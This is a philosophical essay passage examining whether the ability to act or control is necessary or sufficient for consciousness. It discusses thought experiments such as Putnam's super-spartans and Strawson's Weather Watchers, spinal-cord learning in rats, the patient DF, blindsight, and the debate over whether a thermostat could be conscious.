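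In 2009 Jakob Hohwy objected to using agency as a guide to consciousness. He argued that if scientists treat voluntary control as the mark of consciousness, they will discover what happens in the brain when people exert their will, which may differ from what happens when people have experiences. Liu answers that this would be a mistake only if agency and consciousness were as loosely connected as the wind and falling leaves. If neither can exist without the other, looking for one is a way of looking for the other. That is correct, but this reply works only if the four-step argument succeeds.

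I doubt that it does, because of the word "potential".

Suppose a subject sees a grey sky and has no power to act, not even to shift its attention. In a weak sense, the grey is a potential reason, because the subject could act on it if it acquired the power to act. Premise 2 is then easy to accept, but premise 3 is false, since subjects without agency have potential reasons too. In a stronger sense, the grey is a potential reason only if the subject already has a power whose use the grey could guide. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 becomes the claim that every conscious subject has such a power, which is what Liu set out to prove. His examples of people noticing laptops and getting angry don't help, because those people can all act.

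Liu's account of the self raises a further doubt. He distinguishes the agent from three other selves: one to whom experiences are present, one to whom things matter, and one who wants things without necessarily acting on those wants. He holds that these three serve the agent. But he also describes people with depersonalisation, whose bodies and experiences are present to them but no longer seem to matter. If experience can continue when the self to whom things matter fails, Liu needs to explain why it couldn't also continue without the agent.

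Liu also applies his thesis to diagnosis. Doctors call patients with brain injuries *minimally conscious* if they sometimes follow commands, or if they cry at something sad but not at something neutral. Other patients open their eyes but show only reflexes. Lionel Naccache has argued that the first group's behaviour shows that the cortex is working, not that the patient is conscious. Morten Overgaard has asked how anyone can be sure that the second group feels nothing. Liu defends the diagnosis. He argues that when a patient opens her eyes on request, the request seems to be her reason, and that only something she is conscious of can be her reason.

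This defence needs only premise 1, that whatever acts for a reason is conscious, and not the claim that whatever is conscious can act. Doctors would need something like the second claim to conclude that a patient who shows no purposeful behaviour, even in a scanner, has no experiences. If that claim is false, they could overlook someone who is in pain and can't do anything at all about it.

### How much of our thinking do we do?

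Galen Strawson (2003) argues in *Mental ballistics* that very little of what goes on in our minds is action. According to Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson accepts only two kinds of mental action: acts of will and *catalysis*, which means preparing one's mind to receive thoughts that then come on their own.

When you multiply 17 by 19, you can set yourself the problem, but you can't choose to have the answer, 323, come to you. You might multiply 17 by 20 and then subtract 17, but the idea of doing it that way also came to you. Strawson thinks the same is true of judgements, creative ideas and even decisions, because nobody intentionally controls what they turn out to be. He calls choice a "distinctively rational reflex". Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's view that perception resembles a reflex but that we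 have great freedom in how we think about things.

Strawson's standard for what counts as an action may be too high. A gardener can't make a seed sprout by choosing to, but growing tomatoes is still something she does. Even if he is right, two kinds of mental action remain, so he has made the mental-action version less plausible but hasn't refuted it. If we direct our thoughts only by nudging them occasionally, it would be strange for all experience to depend on those nudges, including experience during the long stretches between them.

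In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger argues that people often lack even the ability to give the nudge, which challenges the view that having this ability is what matters. He calls it mental autonomy, the ability to suspend or end one's current train of thought, and claims that we lack it for roughly two thirds of our conscious lives. For example, a man lost in a daydream may be unable to stop because he hasn't noticed that his mind has wandered.

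He does keep the ability in a looser sense, as a French speaker can still speak French while thinking about something else. But people also keep abilities in this sense during dreamless sleep, so the ability can't explain why the daydreamer has experiences and the sleeper doesn't. It might still be necessary for experience, but so far there is little evidence that it is.

### The will in dreams

In a *lucid* dream, the dreamer knows she is dreaming and can sometimes direct what happens. In 1981 Stephen LaBerge and colleagues reported that lucid dreamers could signal to researchers with eye movements agreed in advance, so these dreamers could act. But in most dreams people don't know they are dreaming, and things just seem to happen to them.

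Maine de Biran thought the will was completely absent from dreams. Husserl disagreed. He described falling asleep as a gradual letting go, in which a person's interests fade and things lose their attraction, so that someone nodding off is hardly tempted by a delicious dish. He thought this process ends only in dreamless sleep, so a dreamer still has some will. He could say this because he had come to use "will" broadly, for habits such as riding a bicycle as well as for decisions. Liu adds that a dreamer who sees a man in a suit shoot somebody may try to find out what is going on, and that some people report solving mathematical problems in dreams.

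But dreaming of trying isn't necessarily trying, just as dreaming of running isn't running. Bayne points out that people can experience themselves as acting when they aren't. This objection is less convincing for the mathematical problems, since a dreamer who reaches the right answer has presumably done some thinking. Strawson, however, would say the answer simply came to her.

Husserl's broad notion of the will also makes his view hard to test. In 1919 he wrote that striving is a mode of all consciousness. If he meant this as a discovery, dreams should be a good test of it. But if it is true by his definition of "striving", no dream could count against it, and we can't learn from it what a conscious being must be able to do. His description of falling asleep doesn't show that consciousness requires striving either, because changes in the brain may weaken will and experience together.

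Many people see faces or landscapes as they fall asleep, which appear and dissolve without forming a story. These images seem to involve no exertion of will, but the people who see them could usually rouse themselves a moment later. Such experiences are therefore good evidence that one can be conscious without acting mentally at the time, but much weaker evidence that one can be conscious without being able to act mentally. Philosophers have turned to thought experiments to consider a subject that lacks even that ability.

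### Spartans who never wince

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" to attack logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are really about actual and possible behaviour. A related view still has defenders, such as Rowland Stout, who believes that a state of mind may just be a disposition to behave in a certain way.

Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", whose adults have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain, though they admit to being in agony in pleasant, well-modulated voices. After millions of years, their children are born speaking the language and sharing the same ideals, so nobody in the community shows pain in the usual way. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that she will scream if the pain lasts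 another minute, and that this would disgrace her family.

Putnam concluded that pain normally causes certain behaviour, but only in combination with a creature's beliefs and desires. If nobody had ever winced, we might never have learned to talk about pain, but it doesn't follow that pain couldn't have existed.

He also explained how we might find out that the super-super-spartans were in pain. Suppose that human brains gave off waves that a simple code turned into English sentences matching people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code produced coherent complaints of pain from the super-super-spartans' brain waves, it would be unreasonable to attribute this to chance. A spike of activity that accompanies pain in humans would be much weaker evidence, because it could have many other causes. The slow waves in a disconnected hemisphere are more like this spike than like the decoded sentences.

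Putnam's story is a good objection to cruder forms of logical behaviourism, but not to the intervention requirement. The super-spartans keep their faces still by a great effort of will, so they are acting whenever they are in pain. They also remain disposed to scream, because they would scream if they stopped caring about their ideals. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviourism on similar grounds, arguing that most behaviourists claim only that a state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave.

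### The Weather Watchers

In his earlier book, Strawson imagined subjects who lack even the disposition to behave. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't behave in any way.

Weather Watchers still have some agency. Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson is concerned with overt, public behaviour, not with mental actions such as arithmetic. A Weather Watcher may therefore be able to count the days since it last rained, or turn her attention from the wind to the clouds. She might even resolve to stop hoping for sunshine.

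If Weather Watchers are possible, they refute the claim that a conscious being must be able to move its body or have moved it in the past. Integrated information theory, which requires no outward action, gives no reason to rule them out. But they don't refute the mental-action version. A counterexample to that would have to be a conscious being that can't perform mental actions either.

We can imagine a Weather Watcher who can't direct her attention, which always goes to whatever is brightest or loudest. She can't set herself a question or prepare her mind for an answer, so she lacks both of the mental actions Strawson accepts. Thoughts still come to her, and one may lead to another, as when the sight of a dark cloud makes her think of rain. She feels cold and wishes it were warmer, but she can't do anything about it, even in her own mind. She has all of Liu's four selves except the agent.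 We'll call her a *purely receptive subject*.

| | Super-super-spartan | Weather Watcher | Purely receptive subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can move her body | Yes | No | No |
| Is disposed to behave in some way | Yes | No, according to Strawson | No |
| Can direct her thoughts or attention | Yes | Yes, for all the story says | No |
| Has thoughts that lead to other thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Strawson's definition of a mental being in *Mental Reality* leaves room for a purely receptive subject. He counts something as a mental being if there is something it is like to be it, or if it is now capable of experience given, say, the right stimulation. The only capacity he mentions is the capacity to have experiences, not to act. But he says he is expressing an intuition rather than giving an argument, so his definition doesn't show that such a subject is possible.

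### Could she have pains and desires?

Functionalists can deny that the receptive subject really wishes for warmth. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes functionalism as the view that each type of mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs and mental states. On this view, a feeling is a pain partly because of what it leads to, such as drawing back or trying to think about something else. The same goes for desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the receptive subject's supposed wish doesn't lead her to try anything.

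This argument is strong for desires, fairly strong for pains, and much weaker for seeing grey or hearing thunder, which don't seem to involve trying to do anything. If the receptive subject experiences even the grey of the sky, the mental-action version is false, whether or not any of her states counts as pain. Block's description, taken literally, does exclude her, because it makes every type of mental state partly a disposition to act, including seeing grey. But her states do lead to other states, since the cloud makes her think of rain and that thought may make her gloomy. A functionalist who wants to exclude her has to explain why that isn't enough, and why even seeing grey must involve a disposition to *act*.

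Milligan argues that even desires don't always come with a disposition to act. Suppose your friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is H₂O. You may sincerely want the theory to be true, for your friend's sake, although you can do nothing to make it true and aren't frustrated by this. But you have many other desires that you can act on. Even if Milligan is right about this desire, it doesn't follow that somebody could have only desires like it. Similarly, any one runner in a race could finish behind another, but it doesn't follow that all of them could.

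### Is a blocked disposition still a disposition?

Perhaps the Weather Watchers are disposed to act but lack the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Janet craves a mango but isn't willing to go shopping for one. She is still disposed to get one, and would if it were more convenient. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker (2017) hold that a desire is a disposition to act, so they need an answer to the Weather Watchers, and *On Desire 2018. Part 19* suggests that they found the example especially troublesome. They could say that a Weather Watcher who wants shelter is disposed to look for it and would do so if she had legs.

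Milligan agrees that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions, and thinks this is part of what makes paralysis so frustrating. But if we put no limit on the conditions that can trigger a disposition, everything will have every disposition. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body isn't, even though it would applaud if somebody assembled it into a copy of him. He therefore accepts Strawson's proposal that the triggering conditions can't include turning the thing into an agent.

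This limit clearly applies to the purely receptive subject. She could act only if something first made her an agent, so she has no blocked dispositions. The Weather Watchers are a less clear case. If they can already do sums in their heads, they are agents of a kind before anyone gives them legs, and Strawson's limit alone doesn't exclude the disposition to look for shelter. Milligan thinks a further limit should rule out some changes to existing agents. Growing legs, along with the nerves and brain tissue to control them, looks like one of those changes. If so, the Weather Watchers lack the disposition, as Strawson intended.

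### Does imagining her show that she could exist?

If the intervention requirement is only a law of nature, these stories have no bearing on it. The question would then be whether such beings ever occur. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that they do, because senses and feelings use up resources without helping a creature that can't use them. Sea squirts, for example, swim as larvae, then attach themselves to a surface and break down much of the nervous system they swam with. But neither this nor William James's argument settles whether an individual that lost its agency would lose its experiences too.

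The stories matter more to Liu, whose claim covers every possible case. But a story can seem to make sense at first and still describe something impossible. For example, a story could describe a barber who shaves all the men in his village who don't shave themselves, and no others. This barber can't exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

Putnam accepts that a story may hide a contradiction like this. He is more suspicious of philosophers who find no contradiction but still claim to detect a deeper absurdity. Their favourite example was that everything doubled in size last night, which they thought was meaningless because nobody could tell. Putnam replies that we could tell if, for instance, the speed of light hadn't doubled too, because light would now seem to travel half as fast. Someone who thinks a purely receptive subject is absurd should be able to say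 what is wrong with the story.

A description can be free of contradiction and still describe something impossible. "A glass of water containing no hydrogen" doesn't contradict itself, but no such glass is possible, because water is H₂O. If consciousness is identical to a kind of control signal, as Moffat proposes, then a purely receptive subject may be impossible in the same way, however easily we can imagine one. But this is a reason to reject such a subject only if we already have good evidence that consciousness is that kind of signal.

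Liu's own comparison makes his claim look doubtful. You can't imagine a patch of colour that covers no area, but it is much easier to imagine hearing thunder while being unable to do anything about it, even turn your attention away. This isn't conclusive, because anyone who imagines being such a subject is directing her own thoughts, and she may not notice how much of her own agency she has included in what she imagines.

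## Can control go on without awareness?

A system that controls something without having any experiences would be the opposite of a purely receptive subject, which would have experiences without controlling anything. One clear case of such a system would show that control is not sufficient for consciousness. The bodies of people and other animals contain several candidates.

### Regulation that nobody feels

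When someone stands up, blood sinks towards their legs and the pressure in their arteries falls. Stretch sensors in the walls of the large arteries then fire less often. *Neural Control of Tissue Perfusion* explains that the brainstem processes these signals and adjusts the nerves to the heart and blood vessels. The heart beats faster, the vessels narrow and the pressure recovers. This reflex is a feedback controller, like a thermostat, and without it the person might faint.

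The target of the reflex can change. *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors* argues that when blood pressure rises during exercise and stress, the reflex keeps working around a new target. Until about 1980, most physiologists believed that something overrode the reflex or switched it off at those times. If the paper is right, the reflex is more flexible than a thermostat, whose target changes only when somebody turns the dial.

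People may notice their hearts pounding, but they don't feel their blood pressure, which is why high blood pressure can go undetected for years. The reflex that regulates blood pressure also works during dreamless sleep, when the sleeper seems to experience nothing. So this kind of control doesn't make a person conscious. It is harder to rule out that the reflex itself has experiences that the person doesn't share.

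### A spinal cord that learns

The blood-pressure reflex is largely inborn, so someone might say that a system is conscious only if it can *learn* to control something. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments that test whether this kind of learning needs a brain.

Grau and colleagues cut a rat's spinal cord partway down its back, so that no signals pass along the cord between its brain and its hind legs. After the rat has recovered, it rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. Whenever one leg is extended, a wire taped to its paw touches a salt solution, which completes a circuit and delivers a shock to a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the solution and ends the shock. Over 30 minutes, the leg stays up for longer and longer at a time, so it gets less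 shock. Grau and colleagues say that the rat perceives no pain, because the cut also severs the fibres that carry pain signals to the brain.

A second, "yoked" rat has had the same operation. It gets a shock whenever the first, "master" rat does, whatever its own leg is doing. Its leg bends at each shock but doesn't learn to stay up. The comparison matters because shocks can change a leg in ways that have nothing to do with control, such as by tiring the muscle or making the nerves more excitable. Both rats get the same shocks at the same times, so these effects should be similar in both. The difference is in what moving the leg would do:

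Master: P(shock | do(leg down)) = 1 and P(shock | do(leg up)) = 0

Yoked: P(shock | do(leg down)) = P(shock | do(leg up))

If only the master's leg learns to stay up, the cord must be sensitive to this difference.

The psychologists Church and Lerner objected that the early studies, which used other measures, could have gotten the same results without any learning. If the yoked rat's leg happens to drop first, it stays in the solution until the master's leg drops too and both rats get a shock. The master's leg never has to wait for a shock, so it spends less time in the solution even if neither cord has learned anything.

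Grau and colleagues therefore measured how long the leg stays up at a time. For each minute of training:

average time up = (60 − seconds in solution) / (number of times the leg bends + 1)

If a leg spends 6 seconds of one minute in the solution and bends 26 times, the average is 54/27 = 2 seconds. If it spends 3 seconds of a later minute in the solution and bends 18 times, the average is 57/19 = 3 seconds. Church and Lerner's explanation doesn't predict this increase. A purely mechanical master leg would bend more often than a yoked one, so if anything its average should be shorter.

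The training also had lasting effects. When the researchers later gave all the rats shocks that depended on leg position, the former masters learned faster than rats that had never had a shock. The yoked rats didn't learn, even though their legs bent more often than the other rats' legs did. Six minutes of uncontrollable shocks can prevent learning for up to 48 hours, even if the shocks are to the other leg or the tail.

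The cord probably learns without knowing what it is doing. Delaying the end of each shock by a tenth of a second made no difference, whereas delaying its start by the same amount disrupted learning, so the cord isn't learning to switch the shock off. Grau and colleagues suggest that it learns to associate a certain leg position with the start of a shock, and then bends the leg as the leg approaches that position. If so, it shouldn't matter whether gravity or an experimenter moves the leg. The yoked design therefore shows that the cord is sensitive to the consequences of the leg's position, but not that it can distinguish movements it causes from those with other causes.

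The learning is also inflexible, since researchers can't use the same shock to train the leg to straighten instead. Some of the changes from training are outside the cord. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that numbing the cord before training prevents learning. But after training, the leg stays up even if researchers remove the part of the cord that did the learning. Curare applied to the muscle soon makes the leg drop, so the training seems to strengthen the connection between nerve and muscle.

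Most people would not attribute experiences to a severed length of spinal cord. If they are right, a system can learn to control something from the consequences of its actions without being conscious.

### Posting a card through a slot

DF, the patient who can post a card through a slot without seeing which way the slot slants, is a different case because she is plainly conscious. Carbon monoxide from a water heater damaged her brain in 1988, when she was 34. In 1991 Goodale, Milner and colleagues reported that she could not turn a card to match the slot's angle while she kept her arm still, so her difficulty was not just in describing the angle. Milner (2017) adds in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* that videos of a similar test showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as she began to reach for the slot.

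She did much the same with blocks of different widths. Her finger and thumb opened by a suitable amount as she reached for a block, but when she tried to show its width with them, the gap was unrelated to its actual width. Goodale and Milner (2006) concluded in *One brain* that she guided her movements by visual cues "of which she seemed completely unaware".

Her control has limits. With a T-shaped slot she succeeded only about half the time, and when she failed she was usually off by about 90°, as though her hand were following one of the slot's edges. When researchers removed a block and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer varied with the block's width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the width after 30 seconds.

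Later tests have qualified the original findings. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s results with those of 20 new volunteers of a similar age. She posted the card slightly less well than they did, but the gap between what she could do and what she could report was still far larger than theirs.

Thomas Schenk offered a more serious challenge. He used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to touch, and DF's grip stopped adjusting to its width. He suggested that she had been relying on touch to make up for her poor vision. Whitwell and colleagues then placed a real block behind the mirror. Its width never changed, so touching it couldn't tell her the width of the block she saw, yet her grip matched the visible block again. They think that in Schenk's experiment, with nothing to touch,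 she was only pretending to grasp, which requires a conscious impression of the block. Two of them had carried out the original work, but their experiment counts strongly against Schenk's explanation.

Schenk also found, as *Sharing the World* recounts, that DF can judge which of two dots is nearer to her finger but not which is nearer to a cross. She may therefore have lost information about how things are arranged relative to one another, rather than having lost perception and kept control of action. She may be aware of more than the early tests suggested. But this doesn't show that she is aware of the slot's angle, which she still can't report.

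DF's case is good evidence that a person can control a movement using information she isn't aware of, but weaker evidence that control can occur without any awareness. She sees the colour of objects, understands the request and decides to post the card. Only the adjustment of her hand seems to happen without her awareness, so the case doesn't show that a being with no experiences could do the whole task.

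### Walking round unseen obstacles

People with *blindsight* have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they do better than chance when researchers make them guess what is there.

A patient called TN lost sight in his whole visual field after two strokes. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, describes how he walked down a long corridor and went round the barriers placed in it. According to Hanover College's teaching materials, the researchers had told TN that the corridor was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane, yet he sidestepped a box and avoided a tripod, and afterwards he didn't know whether anything had been in his way. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* notes that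 he might have used echoes, but the silence during the experiment makes this very unlikely.

The philosopher Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that such patients do see consciously, but poorly. They may say they see nothing because their experience is too faint or strange for them to count it as seeing. He draws on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone detects a stimulus from how readily they report it.

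Suppose that a stimulus raises some signal in a patient's brain by 1.5 units on average, and that the signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If she says "I saw it" only when the signal is above 3, she will deny seeing about 93% of the stimuli. But suppose researchers present the stimulus in one of two intervals and make her choose between them. If she picks the interval with the stronger signal, she will be right about 86% of the time:

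P(correct) = Φ(1.5 / √2) ≈ 0.86

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The patient appears to have blindsight only because she is cautious about saying that she sees. In support of this explanation, *The nature of blindsight* reports that some patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of a signal than when asked whether they "see" it.

However, the calculation doesn't show whether she *experiences* the weaker signals. The percentages would be the same whether the signals were faint experiences or unconscious brain activity. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that Phillips can explain some studies but doubt that he can explain them all.

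Researchers can learn more about awareness by giving people more than two answers to choose from. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four steps, from no experience through a brief glimpse to a clear experience. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual blindsight results in a patient called GR, then asked her for graded ratings. These ratings suggested that her correct answers didn't come from unconscious vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested SL, whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, and found that the measure of awareness affected whether her vision seemed unconscious.

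Some researchers now make a broader claim that includes healthy people. They argue that when people report no experience at all on a graded scale, their performance on goal-directed tasks falls to chance. A yes-or-no question can hide this drop. Suppose someone answers "not seen" on 100 trials. On 40 of them she had a glimpse and chose correctly 80% of the time, and on the other 60 she experienced nothing and guessed correctly 50% of the time. Her overall score is 62%, which looks like unconscious perception, although the trials with glimpses account for all of her above-chance performance.

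This is a reasonable criticism of many experiments, and it makes blindsight weaker evidence than it first seems. TN may have had faint impressions of the box that he didn't count as seeing. But on the graded scale, a person may report a glimpse because she feels inclined towards one answer, so the scale may partly measure her confidence.

Even if the broader claim is right, it concerns purposeful human choices. It would make such choices good evidence of awareness, roughly as doctors already take a patient's ability to follow commands as a sign of awareness. It doesn't imply that people are aware of regulating their blood pressure, or that a severed spinal cord feels anything.

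### Could another subject be having the experience?

DF can tell us what she sees, but not whether the part of her brain that turns her hand has experiences. Similarly, the fact that a rat's brain receives no pain signals doesn't prove that its severed spinal cord feels nothing. Someone who thinks control is sufficient for consciousness can therefore reply that these parts have experiences of their own but can't report them.

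As with an isolated hemisphere, the lack of a report isn't evidence either way, so the reply is hard to refute. But anyone who already thought a spinal cord was very unlikely to be in pain has no reason to change their mind.

If the reply is right, there are also a great many subjects. Whitwell and colleagues argue that the visual pathway guiding DF's grasp works much like everyone else's. If her pathway has visual experiences that she doesn't share, yours presumably does too, so at least two subjects see a cup whenever you pick one up. Other subjects would regulate your blood pressure, temperature and pupil size. Single cells also regulate their contents, so each of them would be a subject too. Many of these subjects would overlap, since the brainstem takes part in several control loops.

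Another problem with thinking the rats' severed spinal cords are conscious is that either an intact rat was already at least two subjects, or the surgeon created a second subject by cutting the cord. The same would be true of people with severed cords. An operation on such a person's foot might hurt a second subject in her body, which couldn't report the pain, while she felt nothing.

The blood-pressure reflex could have experiences of its own. It is reasonable to ask whether a hemispherotomy leaves two subjects in one skull, but in that case the possible second subject is half a cortex. The main reason to think the reflex might have experiences is that it controls something, and whether control is enough for consciousness is the question at issue.

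Someone who holds that control is sufficient for consciousness could reduce the number of conscious subjects by adding a condition. Integrated information theory says that where systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated causal power is conscious. Solms would require several competing needs, which the reflex lacks. Either condition would exclude most of the extra subjects, but adopting one would mean giving up the claim that control is sufficient, because both require something more.

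## Could a thermostat be aware of anything?

A thermostat is a simpler test of whether control is sufficient for consciousness than a reflex or a severed spinal cord, because it isn't part of a conscious animal. If control were sufficient, a thermostat would have experiences, however faint. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to say what rules it out.

### Does a thermostat believe that the room is cold?

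Much of the debate about thermostats concerns belief, not experience. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued that machines can have beliefs, with the thermostat as his simplest example. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on.

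McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, rather than a list of the physical states that count as beliefs. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as new observations come in, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does, so we should ascribe none to a stone. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars, so complexity isn't what matters.

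He thought this way of talking was useful. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is only metaphor. Our tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes themselves. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and Searle thought it obvious that a piece of metal on the wall has no such beliefs. He also objected that a theory on which thermostats have minds can't explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. But he acknowledged that he was asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs.

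McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he ascribed beliefs to a system only where this was the best way to express what someone knows about it, and not to telephones or light switches. For example, if you tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand what is going to happen. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count nothing or one thing, but the system should still include 0 and 1.

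Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) defends a similar position, that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires really does have them. Dennett accepted that a thermostat is a very poor example. Its states are hardly *about* temperature, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. But we could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and its states would be more definitely about heat. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which a device begins to represent the world.

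These arguments about belief don't settle whether a thermostat feels anything. McCarthy's criteria concern how best to describe a machine, and Dennett's concern how well we can predict it. A thermostat could meet both for believing that the room is cold without feeling cold. McCarthy defined awareness as belief in certain sentences, and his thermostat is aware in that sense that the room is cold, but such awareness needn't involve experience. Even if Searle is right that thermostats have no beliefs, that wouldn't show that they feel nothing, since a newborn baby can be in pain though it presumably has no superstitious or dogmatic beliefs.

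### Where would experience stop?

David Chalmers has given the best-known argument for taking conscious thermostats seriously. He began with a reply to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had used NETtalk, a small artificial neural network that deals with the sounds of English, as a model of conscious experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked, only half seriously, why Lloyd had stopped at something so complicated. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Chalmers then considered what consciousness might require that a thermostat lacks:

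1. It doesn't require the ability to report experiences, since dogs and cats can't report theirs and presumably have some.
2. It doesn't seem to require introspection. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience, and a dog might see things without being able to think about seeing.
3. Complexity alone can't be the answer. Living things have to be complex because adaptation and reproduction require it, and anyone who says the same of consciousness must say what the complexity is for.
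4. In a process such as colour vision, what seems most essential is that the system tells certain things apart and uses the information to control its behaviour. Even very simple systems can do this.

Chalmers concluded that there might just possibly be something it is like to be a thermostat. To show how simple an experience might be, he imagined a creature so badly damaged that it could experience only hot and cold.

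In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) proposed that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. On this view, a thermostat with three states would have three simple experiences. He compared them to a visual field that is entirely black, white or grey, but said that even this comparison overstates the thermostat's experiences, because colours and visual fields have a rich structure. Nobody could imagine the thermostat's experiences, just as a person blind from birth cannot imagine sight.

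In a review of Chalmers's book, Searle called the idea that consciousness is everywhere absurd. In a letter that The New York Review of Books published in May 1997, Chalmers answered that he had only explored this idea and remained agnostic about it. Searle replied that agnostics don't devote a whole section to what it is like to be a thermostat. He also argued that Chalmers's premises, taken together, imply that everything is conscious.

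If all information has an experiential aspect, and there is information wherever one thing affects another, then there is experience everywhere. Chalmers was entitled to explore this hypothesis without asserting it, but anyone agnostic about the conclusion must also be agnostic about at least one premise. He seems to have been, since he admitted in the book that he had no knockdown argument that information is what links physical processes to experience.

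Without that proposal, the four steps are much weaker support for conscious thermostats than they may seem. They show that a creature can lack any one of several abilities and still be conscious if it has many others. A dog can't describe its pain, but it can learn, remember, hesitate and run away. It doesn't follow that something could lack all of these abilities and still have experiences.

The lack of an obvious point at which experience disappears as systems get simpler also proves little. No particular grain turns a collection of sand into a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Chalmers could reply that a small pile can be a borderline heap, but there can't be a borderline case of feeling something, because even a very faint pain is a pain. If he is right, experience either begins suddenly at some point or is present in even the simplest systems. But nature has many sudden changes,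 such as ice melting at a particular temperature, and we may just not know where experience begins.

### Stuck to the wall

Chalmers thought that anyone who finds the idea of conscious thermostats crazy should at least explain why. Wilson (2018) tries to do so in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, arguing that consciousness is an adaptation that helps animals deal with the problems of living, such as interacting with one another, responding to surprises, learning new skills and rehearsing what they are about to do. These activities are difficult to automate, and Wilson suggests that consciousness achieves them more efficiently than an unconscious mechanism could. An unconscious machine that could do everything a squirrel does might need too much energy and too much fragile hardware to survive in a forest.

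A thermostat has none of these problems. Her short answer to Chalmers is that "it is stuck to the wall". It also has nothing like a cortex, or like the parts of an insect's brain that support learning, and it doesn't compete to reproduce, make decisions or need a world presented to it.

That answer can't be taken literally, because a robot vacuum cleaner isn't stuck to anything, and most people doubt that it feels anything either. Wilson's longer answer gives a good reason not to expect consciousness in a thermostat, since nothing would explain why it was there. But a useful property can also exist where it has no use. Wilson's examples are weight, which keeps animals on the ground but didn't evolve and is also found in stones, and light, which fireflies evolved to produce but stars produce without evolving. Perhaps consciousness, too, already existed outside living things and evolution made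 use of it. She accepts that this is a real possibility, and that someone might build a conscious machine by copying the relevant features of animals. But she replies that defenders of conscious thermostats have no clear idea of what they are attributing. They say it is "very simple", but they aren't entitled to imagine the kind of simple experience a worm might have.

Wilson also argues that if her behaviour were no more flexible than a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. This rule is sensible in most cases, but it fails for Scott Smith, who was less flexible than a thermostat under curare and remained fully conscious. Wilson allows for people like him. She thinks experiences are unlikely unless there are decisions to make that bear on survival and reproduction, there once were such decisions, or somebody has deliberately built a simulation of experiencing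 and deciding. Apart from the exception for deliberate simulations, this is close to the history version of the intervention requirement. It accounts for Smith, but it also implies that a being can be conscious while controlling nothing outside itself.

### What the thermostat could know

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives a different reason for doubting that thermostats are conscious. He objects to placing thermostats and brains on one scale of information processing. A thermostat's state carries information about temperature only for an observer who knows what its sensor responds to. If we replaced the sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the thermostat would work the same way. Brette concludes that a thermostat can't be conscious of temperature.

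This may be right, but it leaves open whether the thermostat could be conscious of something else. A reader of Brette's essay pointed out that applying an electric current to the visual cortex makes a person see a flash when there is no light. The person's experience is real even though the signal is misleading. Similarly, a thermostat connected to a random number generator might have experiences that have nothing to do with the room.

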